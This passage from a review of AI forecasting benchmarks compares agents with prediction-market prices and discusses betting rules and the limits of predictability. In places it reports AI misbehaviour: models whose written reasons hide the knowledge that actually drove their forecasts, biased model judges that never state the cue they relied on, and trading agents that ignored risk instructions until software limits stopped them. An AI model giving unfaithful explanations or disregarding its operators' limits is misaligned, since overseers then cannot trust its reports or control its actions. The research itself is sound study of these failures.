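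The other three cases illustrate types of error. In the first, an agent gives a specific but unofficial report more weight than a newer official statement. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight called Gaganyaan G1 by 15 September, which it did not. When the models could search only the news archive, none gave the launch more than a 40% chance. With only the screened web, four gave it between 50% and 75%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 cited a possible launch window reported on social media, even though the head of the programme had more recently pointed to the end of 2026 or later. With both sources, only the two Qwen models stayed above 30%. This may not be the usual way that search misleads models, because 7 of the 11 questions on which it misled them were about finance, and Wang and colleagues describe none of those.

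Agents also followed a public consensus that proved wrong. They gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. Industry forecasts were well above that figure, and agents that found more pessimistic forecasts treated them as very unlikely. The film earned $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. A 99% forecast was too confident, but about 75% may have been reasonable, so this case is weak evidence of a reasoning error.

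The last type of error is applying correct evidence to the wrong case. The question was whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. Search lowered every model's probability, and with both sources none was above 35%. In the records that Wang and colleagues checked, the models assumed that a gold coin's months-long production schedule applied to every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin that the Mint released in time. The Mint had not announced that it was speeding up production, so better reasoning could have justified a higher probability but not near certainty.

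### Missing information or misreading

Tao and colleagues looked for the causes of ForecastGym's largest errors relative to the market. They selected the 111 points, from 49 questions, at which the models' Brier score was worse than the market price's by more than 0.1.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the outcome and had to name a fact available beforehand that would have improved the forecast. It then looked for that fact in the search results the models had read. If the fact was there, the models had misread it. If not, Gemini checked three other sets of results in order: those the replay had hidden because they showed the market price, those from other search services, and those that Tavily, the main search service, returned later but that had early enough dates.

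Gemini attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. Usually, either another search service had returned the missing fact or the model that planned the searches had not looked for it. Some information, like the album sales data mentioned earlier, did not appear in ordinary search results. In other cases, no public information pointed to the outcome.

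Some models misread the evidence they found. One question required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer would be Yes only if the canal ran at its limit all week. Three of them still put the probability of Yes between 43% and 60%, compared with 6% in the market. In another case, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 American football game for reports on the upcoming one.

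### Why the diagnoses differ

Part of the disagreement comes from who chose the searches. ForecastGym's forecasters rely on another model's searches, so they cannot look for facts missing from the results. In BTF-2 and FABench, agents do their own research, so a reviewer can treat a failure to look for something as poor reasoning. Liptay and colleagues use the Brazilian bill as an example of misunderstood incentives. Under ForecastGym's scheme, the first run would probably count as a case of missing information, because the agent never saw anything about the summit.

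The errors a review finds also depend on which cases it covers and what its reviewers look for. ForecastGym's review covers forecasts that did much worse than the market. Traders can use information that the recorded searches missed, so this selection favours cases in which the model lacked information that traders had. Liptay and colleagues instead asked experts to look for errors of judgment, so it is not surprising that they found that kind. The cases from FABench are too few to show how common each type of error is.

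The studies also differed in who judged the records. Experts reviewed BTF-2's, Wang and colleagues traced FABench's themselves, and ForecastGym used a language model. Asking a model for the one fact that would have improved a forecast works better when the agent lacked information than when it weighed several known facts badly. The order of Gemini's checks biases the results the other way, toward misreading, because a fact that the models had seen counts as misread even if other services also returned it.

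ForecastGym's result is therefore good evidence that its fixed searches missed a lot, but not that agents doing their own research rarely misjudge what they find. The three-to-one ratio also comes from one model's labels for 49 questions. BTF-2 and FABench show that errors of judgment occur, but not what share of all errors they make up.

### Right answers on poor grounds

A review of only inaccurate forecasts misses accurate ones made for bad reasons. If the Nigerian union had gone on strike in November, the agent's 72% forecast would have scored well despite the same omissions. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they did not review such cases. It is hard to tell how much these mistakes reduce accuracy without knowing how often they also occur in accurate forecasts.

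WorldReasoner scores outcome, evidence and reasoning separately for both right and wrong answers, which allows a partial comparison. The evidence score is the share of an agent's sources that also appear in a reference collection made after the outcome. The reasoning score is the share of the five most important events in the reference that appear in the agent's diagram of causes. Chi and colleagues tested six models on up to 120 questions each, excluding questions that opened before a model's training cutoff.

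| Setup and result | Forecasts | Sources in the reference collection | Key events in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only, right answer | 361 | 63.7% | no diagram |
| Search only, wrong answer | 164 | 61.5% | no diagram |
| Search and diagram, right answer | 338 | 62.6% | 10.8% |
| Search and diagram, wrong answer | 187 | 48.0% | 8.0% |

When Chi and colleagues' agents used only search, the sources behind right answers were hardly better than those behind wrong ones, and more than a third of the sources behind right answers were outside the reference collection. When agents also drew a diagram, this gap in sources was larger, but even the diagrams behind right answers contained only about one key event in nine. The study reports only these averages, not how many right answers rested on poor grounds.

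Those scores understate how well grounded the forecasts were. A source counts only if the same article is in the reference, so a different report of the same news gets no credit. An event must match in wording and fall within seven days of the reference date. Some key events may also have happened after the agent made its forecast. A looser comparison of wording raised the average share of key events matched from 9.8% to 14.2%. The reference also contains mistakes. Human annotators accepted 336 of the 492 events they checked, found factual errors in 113 and skipped or could not verify 43.

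Models were right 58.7% of the time without search or other tools, and 68.8% of the time with search. Agents could probably have got many of their right answers without any research, so a right answer by itself is weak evidence that the research was good.

### Whether the written reasons can be trusted

Anyone who knows an outcome may find it too easy to explain. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot biased wording in news, defines hindsight bias as presenting a known outcome as if it had been obvious beforehand. A reader who knows that the Nigerian strike never happened will probably see the signs of a settlement more clearly than anyone did in October.

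Liptay and colleagues present their stronger system as a standard free from this bias because it did not know the outcomes. It does show that a better forecast was possible, but they selected questions by the systems' scores, which depend on the outcomes. If the strike had gone ahead, Opus would have beaten the stronger system and this case would not have been among Opus's failures. A fairer review would pick the questions on which the two systems disagreed most, regardless of outcome, and hide the outcomes from the experts.

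Language models that judge other models' work have similar weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning that a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges both confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but the one that had received a false expert assessment still gave the work a failing verdict. Warning a judge may not prevent such errors. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a warning did not reduce the influence of an earlier score that the judge could see. These studies did not involve forecasts, but they are a reason for caution about ForecastGym's labels, because its judge knew every outcome.

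An agent's written reasons may also not be the ones that produced its forecast. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what was known before 2023. The models still did better on questions whose answers were probably in their training data than on later ones, although human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard. Yet about 98% of the explanations contained no forbidden information. The three models trained specially for reasoning had the least forbidden information in their explanations but the largest unexplained advantage on the earlier questions, 0.097 in Brier score compared with 0.067 for the others. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 2024, a Gemini model wrote that a rough starting point might be 10% to 20%, then answered 4%.

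Live tests prevent an agent from recalling the answers, but its stated reasons can still omit what influenced its forecast. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that model judges preferred answers labelled as recent to those labelled as old, and never gave the label as a reason. An agent can also state its reasons correctly and then ignore them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a poker-playing agent that worked out that its own rule required a raise, then decided not to raise because the hand was of "marginal strength". Similarly, in some BTF-2 cases, Opus reached a good forecast and then moved away from it.

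Replays test an agent's stated reasons more directly. If Piwuna's threat was the reason for the 72% strike forecast, removing the threat from the pages and running the question again should produce a lower forecast.

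## Comparisons with market prices

A prediction-market price is an easily obtained but demanding standard for an agent. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and anyone who knows something the price does not reflect has a reason to trade on it. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 69% of Polymarket's users lose money, so an agent that only matched the price might forecast better than most of them.

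The price also indicates how predictable an event was at the time of the forecast. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that the same event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before it happens. A Brier score of 0.15 could be good for the earlier forecast but poor for the later one.

An agent that can see the market price can repeat it and score about as well as the traders without doing any research. Readers can learn little from a score close to the market's unless they know whether the agent had access to the price.

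### What ForecastBench's market scores measure

ForecastBench gives systems on its tournament leaderboard a market price about ten days old, while baseline models, according to Bastani and colleagues, receive none.

Dominus calculated what a system would score by submitting the market price unchanged. On 11 August 2026, that score was 70.9 on the Brier Index. A system can therefore add nothing to the price on these questions and still score well above 50, which Epoch AI describes as an uninformed guess. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.9 or lower. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

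Copying the market price works well partly because half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. FRI gave its baseline models the same questions with and without the price. Their median score was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored higher still by submitting the price unchanged.

Some leading entries stay very close to the market. One anonymous entry in the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. That doesn't prove copying, since an agent could reach the same number through its own research. The superforecasters saw the price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

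### The test of 527 forecasters

Dominus compared the market with the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. He resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times and checked how often the average difference from the market changed sign. To allow for the number of tests, he applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the one in position k to be below 0.05 × k ÷ 527.

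After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market, up from 437 before it, and none was significantly better. The number of worse entries rose because the correction loosens the threshold when many p-values are small. Their threshold was about 0.042, compared with 0.025 for one side of an ordinary 95% interval. The threshold for the best entries was far stricter. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.004 but needed about 0.0001, and the superforecasters had 0.017 but needed about 0.0002.

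With 2,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005, so at least six entries would have had to reach that minimum for any to pass. Neither of the top two came close to that value, so more resampling would not have changed the result.

Dominus describes the 442 as worse than "the price they were shown", but ForecastBench compares each forecast with the price on the day forecasts are due, which no participant saw. On 3,175 questions for which both prices are available, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older price shown to participants had a score of 0.084. A system that copied the price in its prompt would therefore appear slightly worse than the market, and the difference could become significant over thousands of questions. The 527 entries may also include baseline runs that received no price, since the tournament leaderboard has only 273 entries.

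The count of 442 therefore probably overstates how many systems did worse than the price in their prompts. The leaderboard comparison, in which three-quarters of entries scored no higher than a copier, measures this more directly, though without a significance test. Both results support Dominus' main point that very few systems improve on the market.

FRI told Dominus that the newer price is the right reference for tournament systems because they can use tools to look for recent information. That is a reasonable defence of the scoring rule. FRI had already disclosed that the top models in its original study all had access to the crowd's forecast. The reanalysis also does not contradict FRI's finding that the best AI systems match the superforecasters, because two forecasters can be equally good without either clearly beating the market.

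### Other ways to borrow human forecasts

Removing the market price from the prompt may not hide the crowd's forecast from a model. Paleka and colleagues point out that many test questions come from public forecasting sites, so people's forecasts can also reach a model through its training data or search results. For example, users of the site Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many explained their reasoning. A model trained a year later could have learned the crowd's view from its training data, without using search.

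An agent can borrow its forecast from the market even in a live test, because the market price is legitimate information from before the outcome. Seeing the price can help a lot. Wang and colleagues report that when AIA Forecaster's developers gave the market price to a model that could not search, this closed about 42% of the gap between that model and an agent that could search.

Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd. They object to rewarding a system for matching the crowd's view, but not to letting it see that view, since people see it too. Under this scoring, organisers could show every system the market price. ForecastBench's adjusted market score already measures improvement on the market, which it sets at zero, but the published index does not show the zero point.

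### Three tests that hide the price

To test whether an agent can do the traders' forecasting itself, researchers have to withhold the market price from it. FABench, ForecastGym and *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) all do this.

| | FABench | ForecastGym | TimeSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions compared with a market | 54 | 144 | 150 |
| Time of forecast | Median of 62 days before the deadline, over the whole test | Last two weeks | Five points in each market's life |
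| Who chooses the searches | The agent | A separate model | The agent |
| Source of evidence | News archive and screened web pages | Results recorded live | Web search with a date filter |
| Result | Six of eight models near the market | All models behind | Some models ahead early, all behind late |

FABench blocks 14 prediction-market sites and prohibits agents from using market probabilities. With both search sources, six models scored between 1.8 Brier Index points below the market and 2.7 above it. Without search, all eight models scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below it. Agents apparently found much of the public information that traders had used.

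Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. If the gap between a model and the market varies across questions about as much as the gap between the two Gemini models did on BTF-2, the margin with 54 questions is about four points in either direction, which is larger than the 2.7-point lead. Also, of the 21 questions that Wang and colleagues wrote and paired with a Polymarket contract, 19 differ from their contracts in the source that decides the answer or in how they treat a postponement.

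ForecastGym's filter is stricter, because it removes any search result that shows the question's own price, wherever it was published. On the last forecast before each event, the market had a Brier score of 0.176, and the four ranked models scored between 0.208 and 0.244, about four to seven Brier Index points behind. The market price had scored 0.215 when Tao and colleagues began collecting evidence, up to two weeks earlier, so the models' final scores ranged from slightly better to worse than that earlier price.

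Almost all of the gap came from questions other than standard sports bets. On match winners, points spreads and totals, the models were within 0.004 of the market. They did much worse on questions about things like album sales, review scores and awards. Their average forecast was as well calibrated as the market price but had about half its discrimination.

Tao and colleagues also tried averaging the models' forecasts with the price. If the models had useful information that traders lacked, giving their forecasts a small weight should have improved on the price. But a blend with 20% weight on the models scored 0.179 and one with 50% weight scored 0.189, both slightly worse than the market alone.

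### Early and late in a market's life

Lee and colleagues had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. They measured each model's Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive value means that the model's forecasts were more accurate than the market's prices.

| Share of the market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B |
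|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.085 | −0.132 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 | −0.401 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 | −0.955 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 | −1.018 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.960 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the market price just after a market opened, only Claude did so a quarter of the way through, and none did from the halfway point on. Lee and colleagues suggest that a new market's price leaves out public information that an agent can find, because few people have traded yet. The price becomes harder to beat as more people trade.

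Models also did best when the price was close to 50%. Seven of the ten beat the market when the price was between 40% and 60%, and all ten did far worse than the market when the price was below 10% or above 90%. When Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 percentage points, it beat the market in 81% of the 68 cases near 50% but in only 20% of the 81 cases near certainty.

Part of this pattern comes from the measure. A price near 50% has a Brier score near 0.25 whatever happens, so an agent with a little information can beat it. Near the close, the market's error is small, and dividing by it makes modest gaps look large. If the market's Brier score were 0.05, Claude's −0.829 would correspond to a score of 0.091, only 0.041 higher.

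Hindsight may also have helped the models early on. Lee and colleagues required markets to resolve after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, but half of the markets had been open for at least 89 days. A model could have learned in training about events that happened after its first forecast date. The searches relied on date filters, which have let through later information in other tests. GPT-5.2's early lead was larger without search, at +0.125, so leaked search results can't explain it. Lee and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals, so some of the early leads could be luck.

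Prophet Arena, the live test that Yang and colleagues run on Kalshi events, shows a similar pattern without the risk of leaked outcomes. Several leading models beat the market price when the event was far off, but the market did better in the last hours. Because those models could see the price, their early lead shows that they improved on it but doesn't show that they could have matched it unaided.

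### Why the results differ

Timing probably explains part of the contrast between FABench and ForecastGym. FABench's agents typically forecast about two months ahead, when traders may not yet be paying much attention. ForecastGym covers only the last two weeks, and the market was more accurate than its agents throughout.

The questions also differ. More than half of FABench's 33 Polymarket questions are about finance or the economy, where official releases and company guidance are easy to find. ForecastGym includes more questions about entertainment, and some of the decisive evidence was in sales trackers that ordinary search missed. FABench's agents could also follow up on promising leads, while ForecastGym's had to use another model's searches.

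Stronger models might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked second of eight overall in FABench but still trailed the market by 0.044 in ForecastGym. FABench's small sample may also have made its agents look better than they are. Testing these explanations would require running the same agents on the same markets, with and without control of their searches, at several points before the markets close.

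### Why accurate forecasts can lose money

Traders must also decide how much to bet. Yang and colleagues simulated trading by staking $1 on every market in Prophet Arena, on whichever side looked like better value given the model's forecast. Sports made up 76% of the 1,367 events. All models received the same search results and market prices.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Average amount returned per $1 |
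|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.90 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 |

GPT-5 matched the market's accuracy but still lost about 6 cents per dollar. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate than Grok-4 but lost less, although the intervals for their returns overlap.

Betting the same amount on each question helps explain why the two measures diverge. Suppose an agent correctly gives one event a 70% chance when the price is 50 cents. A $1 bet on it gains 40 cents on average. The agent gives a second event a 4% chance when the price is 2 cents and the true chance is 1%. A $1 bet on it loses 50 cents on average. The agent therefore loses an average of 10 cents over the two bets, although its expected Brier score is better than the market's by about 0.02 per question. An error of three percentage points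 on an unlikely event barely changes the Brier score, but it can cause a large betting loss when the price is only 2 cents.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show how to size bets so that accuracy does produce a profit. For the Brier score, the number of contracts should be proportional to the gap between forecast and price. If p is the forecast, q the price and y the outcome (1 or 0), an agent that buys p − q contracts makes a profit of (p − q)(y − q), and

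2 × profit = (q − y)² − (p − y)² + (p − q)²

The first two terms are the market's squared error minus the agent's. The last term is the squared difference between the market's price and the agent's forecast, which is never negative. An agent with a better average Brier score than the market therefore makes money over the same questions, before fees and the cost of moving the price. In the example above, the agent would buy 20 contracts on the first event for every two on the second, and would expect to gain $4.00 on the first and lose 2 cents on the second.

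The equation also shows how an agent can profit despite being less accurate than the market. If the price is 50%, the true chance is 60% and the agent says 90%, its expected Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the market's 0.25. But the agent still makes money on average, because its forecast is on the same side of the price as the true chance, even though it is far too extreme.

The Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, does not give the same guarantee because it assumes the bettor's probabilities are correct. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes in which the agent is more accurate than the market, but a Kelly bettor still loses 28 cents per dollar on average.

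### Trading experiments

Gu and colleagues' guarantee does not help an agent that is less accurate than the market price. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with FABench's, applied five trading rules to the same archive of forecasts made for Polymarket in *Beyond Forecasting*. They valued unresolved positions at their market price.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
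|---|---|---|
| $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the gap | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 when the gap exceeds five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass the team's risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Risk checks, with a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

Betting more on larger gaps between forecast and market price led to heavy losses here, partly because the forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, so the largest gaps were often the largest mistakes. The rule also set the dollars staked, rather than the number of contracts, in proportion to the gap, so it bought more contracts for the same gap when they were cheap. These two factors may explain why the result seems to contradict Gu and colleagues.

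The profit in the last row is weak evidence for that rule. It comes from 42 trades, and the team tested its own system on an archive from that system's deployment. The experiment does show that the same forecasts can produce very different returns, so readers can learn little about forecasting from a trading result unless they know the trading rule.

Tao and colleagues found no significant profit in ForecastGym. They simulated buying $1 of the side favored by a model's forecast whenever the forecast differed from the market price by more than five percentage points. Selling at the next forecast date lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, because prices tended to move further from the forecast. Holding to the end lost about 4 to 6 cents, but the intervals ran from losses of more than 20 cents to gains of nearly 20 cents or more.

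In another version, Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the market price and chose its own trades. Its forecasts moved about halfway to the price, which improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the price's. Its trades lost 5.4 cents per dollar, with an interval from a loss of 26 cents to a gain of 19, so the experiment does not rule out a respectable profit.

Trading with real money has produced mixed results. *Beyond Forecasting* describes Prediction Arena, in which six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%. They often failed to follow instructions about risk, and only limits built into the software restrained them. Gu and colleagues report "very encouraging" returns from a month of live trading on Kalshi with their own rule, but call the results preliminary. One of them works at Kalshi Research.

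Company founders claim far larger gains. The founder of Preseen told Astral Codex Ten that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises. The blogger believes both claims, but the post includes no trading records to check them against. Founders whose systems lost money are also less likely to report their results.

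### What beating a market would prove

If an agent consistently beat the market price on many unrelated questions in a live test, that would be good evidence that it had found information the price did not reflect, or had weighed public information better than traders had. If the agent could see the price, the result would be evidence about what it added to the price. Matching a hidden price would show that the agent could reproduce the traders' work by itself.

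Neither result would prove that the agent forecasts better than the best people. Many markets have little trading, and the most skilled forecasters may not trade in them. An agent can also beat the market price by finding new information sooner. One ForecastGym question was whether an album or other release would get a Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, above 90. Scores above that level appeared online the day after release, and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market price stayed below 50%. Checking the web promptly is useful, but forecasting tests are meant to measure judgment about uncertain events.

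Large profits are similarly ambiguous, because they could reflect a temporary shortage of competition more than exceptional foresight. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems may make money because they can check hundreds of markets a week, while a person might spend hours finding and analysing one. Preseen's founder said he could not repeat the gain, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems had arrived.

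An agent can also research a question well and still lose to the market. Traders may have private information, and they can all see the price, which is useful evidence that an agent may not be given. Researchers could separate these effects by running each agent on the same live questions with and without the price. The run without the price would test the agent's own research and judgment, and the run with it would show whether the agent can tell when the market is wrong.

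## Whether the test can run out of difficulty

The best systems tend to approach a perfect score on tests with known answers, and researchers then have to write a harder test. Metaculus argues that this will not happen to FutureEval because "tomorrow is unpredictable, and next year even more so", and because its writers can keep making the questions more niche, more precise and longer-term. FutureSearch describes a test built from automatically written questions as "impossible to saturate", partly because writing a hard question takes far less work than forecasting the answer at an expert level.

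Forecasting tests will not run out of questions, because new events keep arriving, but they may eventually stop distinguishing better systems from worse ones. Some events are unpredictable, so no system will ever forecast all of them correctly. This also limits how far any system can improve, and systems close to that limit will be hard to tell apart.

### Three events that people call saturation

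The test could run out of difficulty in three ways. AI systems may exceed the human baseline, which the best of them had roughly matched by the summer of 2026. They may reach the noise floor, the best average score possible when outcomes can't be fully predicted from public information. Or the test may no longer be able to rank systems, which is saturation in the strict sense.

A forecasting test can still rank AI systems and measure improvement after they pass the human baseline. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, it added that ForecastBench was not saturated, because the superforecasters' median is only a reference point and AI systems may exceed it. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago, and competitions between programs still rank them. The human baseline would be the limit of forecasting accuracy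 only if people already extracted everything useful from the available evidence.

A test can also stop being able to rank systems before any of them reaches the noise floor. Three of the four models in ForecastGym had Brier scores within 0.003 of one another, while the market price scored about 0.04 better on the same questions. More accurate forecasts were therefore possible, at least for someone with the traders' information, but the test couldn't show which of the three models was best.

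If several systems reach the floor, their scores will differ only by luck. The test could still distinguish them from weaker systems, so it would remain useful for checking a cheap new model, for example.

### Calculating the noise floor

A perfect forecaster always reports the true probability q, so the expected Brier score derived earlier reduces to q(1 − q). The noise floor of a test is therefore the average of q(1 − q) over its questions.

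Suppose half the questions have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.6. A forecaster who knew these probabilities would expect to score 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, on the first half and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, on the second. The average is 0.165, and no forecaster can expect to beat it. Someone who knew only that 75% of the answers were Yes, and forecast 75% every time, would expect to score 0.1875, which is only 0.0225 worse.

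This perfect forecaster would score only 59.4 on the Brier Index. The best model in FABench, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4. Wang and colleagues calculate that its squared error was about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, and conclude that agents have "ample room for improvement". The mistakes they found in the research records support that conclusion better than the score does, because nobody knows how much of the remaining 69% a better forecaster could have removed.

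The floor is also only an average over many possible outcomes. On 300 questions like those in the example, a perfect forecaster could score anywhere from about 0.144 to 0.186 by luck alone, so a good system can score below the floor in a lucky round.

Systems become hard to rank as they approach the floor because the penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. A forecaster who is ten percentage points away from the true probability on every question scores, on average, only 0.01 worse than a perfect one. In the example, it would take about 500 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would take about 2,000 if the error were five points, and about 13,000 if it were two.

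The log score has a similar floor. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), a theoretical paper on forecasting data series, splits the expected loss into a penalty for departing from the right probabilities and the uncertainty that remains once a forecaster has used all the available information. A more complex model can reduce only the penalty. When the available information is almost no help in predicting the outcome, even a perfect model will barely improve on the base rate. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) describes this as a case where "all methods converge toward the same floor".

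### Why nobody knows where the floor is

These calculations need the true probability of each event, but each event happens only once. If an agent gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast could have been excellent or poor.

Liptay and colleagues encountered this problem when they ran the Claude Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult BTF-2 questions. On 89 questions, or 45%, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They write that they cannot tell which of these outcomes would have surprised any forecaster and which were beyond this agent's ability.

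The 45% figure is less alarming than it looks. The researchers picked these questions partly because an earlier model had scored badly on them, so the set probably includes many surprises. Suppose a perfect forecaster could give the more likely outcome an 86% chance on every BTF-2 question. It would score about 0.119, better than any single agent in the test, but would still be on the wrong side of 50% on about 195 of the 1,417 questions. Luck could therefore explain all 89 failures, but so could a flaw in the model, because eight runs of the same model are likely to repeat its mistakes.

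At least some of the Opus agent's error was avoidable, so the floor is below its score of 0.130. Liptay and colleagues' strongest system scored 0.119, with an interval for the difference of 0.006 to 0.017. The gain is small on average but could matter a lot on individual questions. A forecaster that was already exactly right on 24 of every 25 questions would improve its score by 0.010 if it moved 50 percentage points closer to the truth on the other one.

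The floor for these questions is therefore probably no higher than about 0.119, although luck may have affected that figure. It could be 0.115 or 0.06. Each better system reduces the upper bound on the floor, but no system's score can establish a lower bound.

Averaging forecasts provides another partial test. If a forecaster already gives the true probability, mixing in someone else's forecast can't be expected to help. In BTF-2, the average of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, better than the best of the four, so none of them had reached the floor. If averaging had not helped, that would be much weaker evidence that they had reached it, because several systems could rely on the same wrong report, and averaging would not remove the error. FABench's agents relied on the same wrong information when published forecasts overestimated a film's opening weekend.

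Market prices give another rough estimate of the floor. If every price were the true probability, the floor would be the average of price × (1 − price). But traders can be wrong, and they may have private information.

The floor also depends on what counts as available information. In the earlier example, a newly published data source might divide the questions with a true probability of 0.6 into two equal groups, one at 0.9 and one at 0.3. The floor would then fall from 0.24 to 0.15 for those questions and from 0.165 to 0.12 for the whole test, even though the events had not changed.

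Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that researchers should only say how predictable something is with current data and technology, because error that looks irreducible today may disappear when someone measures the right thing. They conclude that nobody can know how close a field is to the limit of its predictability. A replay with a frozen set of pages at least keeps the available information fixed, while in a live test the lowest achievable error can change whenever a new source appears.

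De Neufville points to flaws that developers could fix. For instance, agents cannot read some web pages that people can, because the pages depend on JavaScript. He takes these flaws as a sign that agents are not close to their ceiling. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show how much agents' scores would improve if they could read those pages.

### What research on people and societies suggests

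Social scientists have tested the limits of prediction with much richer data than a forecasting agent usually has. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, followed up a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict American children's average school grades at age 15. The contestants had 12,942 survey variables, collected between each child's birth and age nine. The best entry's squared error was only 19% lower than that from predicting the mean for every child.

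To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had usually worked upstairs with his parents nearby. In the term the study measured, he worked in the basement and played video games, a change that no survey at age nine could have recorded. His grades recovered after his mother intervened.

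In other cases, the missing information existed when the child was nine, but the survey had not asked for it. Better data could reduce that kind of error, though the interviews did not reveal any small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

A best score of 19% does not prove that the contestants had nearly reached the limit of what could be predicted. They had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from, so their algorithms may have missed real patterns. Forecasting agents also work with current news and usually look months ahead, not six years. But longer forecasts tend to be worse for everyone because, as the basement episode shows, they leave more time for events that have not begun when the forecaster has to answer.

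How accurate a forecast can be also depends on its subject. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) models success as a mixture of luck and skill, where skill means stable qualities that a forecaster could measure. Even the best possible predictor can explain only the part that comes from skill, so it would predict perfectly only if luck played no part.

Organisers can also change the floor by changing the forecast date. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study of what becomes popular on Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter. How fast an item spread early on accounted for almost all of the predictability. A question about a new song's popularity would therefore have a much lower floor if it were asked a few days after the song's release rather than a month before.

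The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think the unavoidable error is high and people are already close to the limit. If they are right, AI systems will reach that limit soon after they match the best human teams.

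The near ties of 2026 fit this prediction, but they also fit the view that AI is passing the human level on its way to much better scores. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten proposed waiting to see, and expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. Continued large gains over human teams on geopolitical questions would count strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor. A plateau would be harder to interpret, since shared sources and training methods could stop systems from improving even if the events could be predicted better.

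### Longer and more obscure questions

Making questions harder does not necessarily make the test better at ranking systems. If every true probability is 10% or 90%, a perfect forecaster's Brier score beats that of a constant 50% forecast by 0.16. If every true probability is between 45% and 55%, the questions are much harder to predict, but the perfect forecaster's advantage is at most 0.0025, so skill hardly affects the score.

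Longer horizons often make it harder for a test to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Yan and Rahal observe that it is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than three elections from now. Evidence becomes less informative as the horizon grows, so good and bad forecasters may both end up close to the base rate.

The results also take longer to arrive. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave 7%, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5% to 10%. Nobody can score these forecasts for 14 years, and by then both systems will be obsolete. Their agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because all three forecasts could be relying on the same reasoning.

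The question about colds may be impossible to settle even in 2040 because, according to FutureSearch's system, the United States does not routinely track colds across the whole population. Obscure questions are also often hard to resolve, such as the earlier one about US sanctions that might never be reported in the news.

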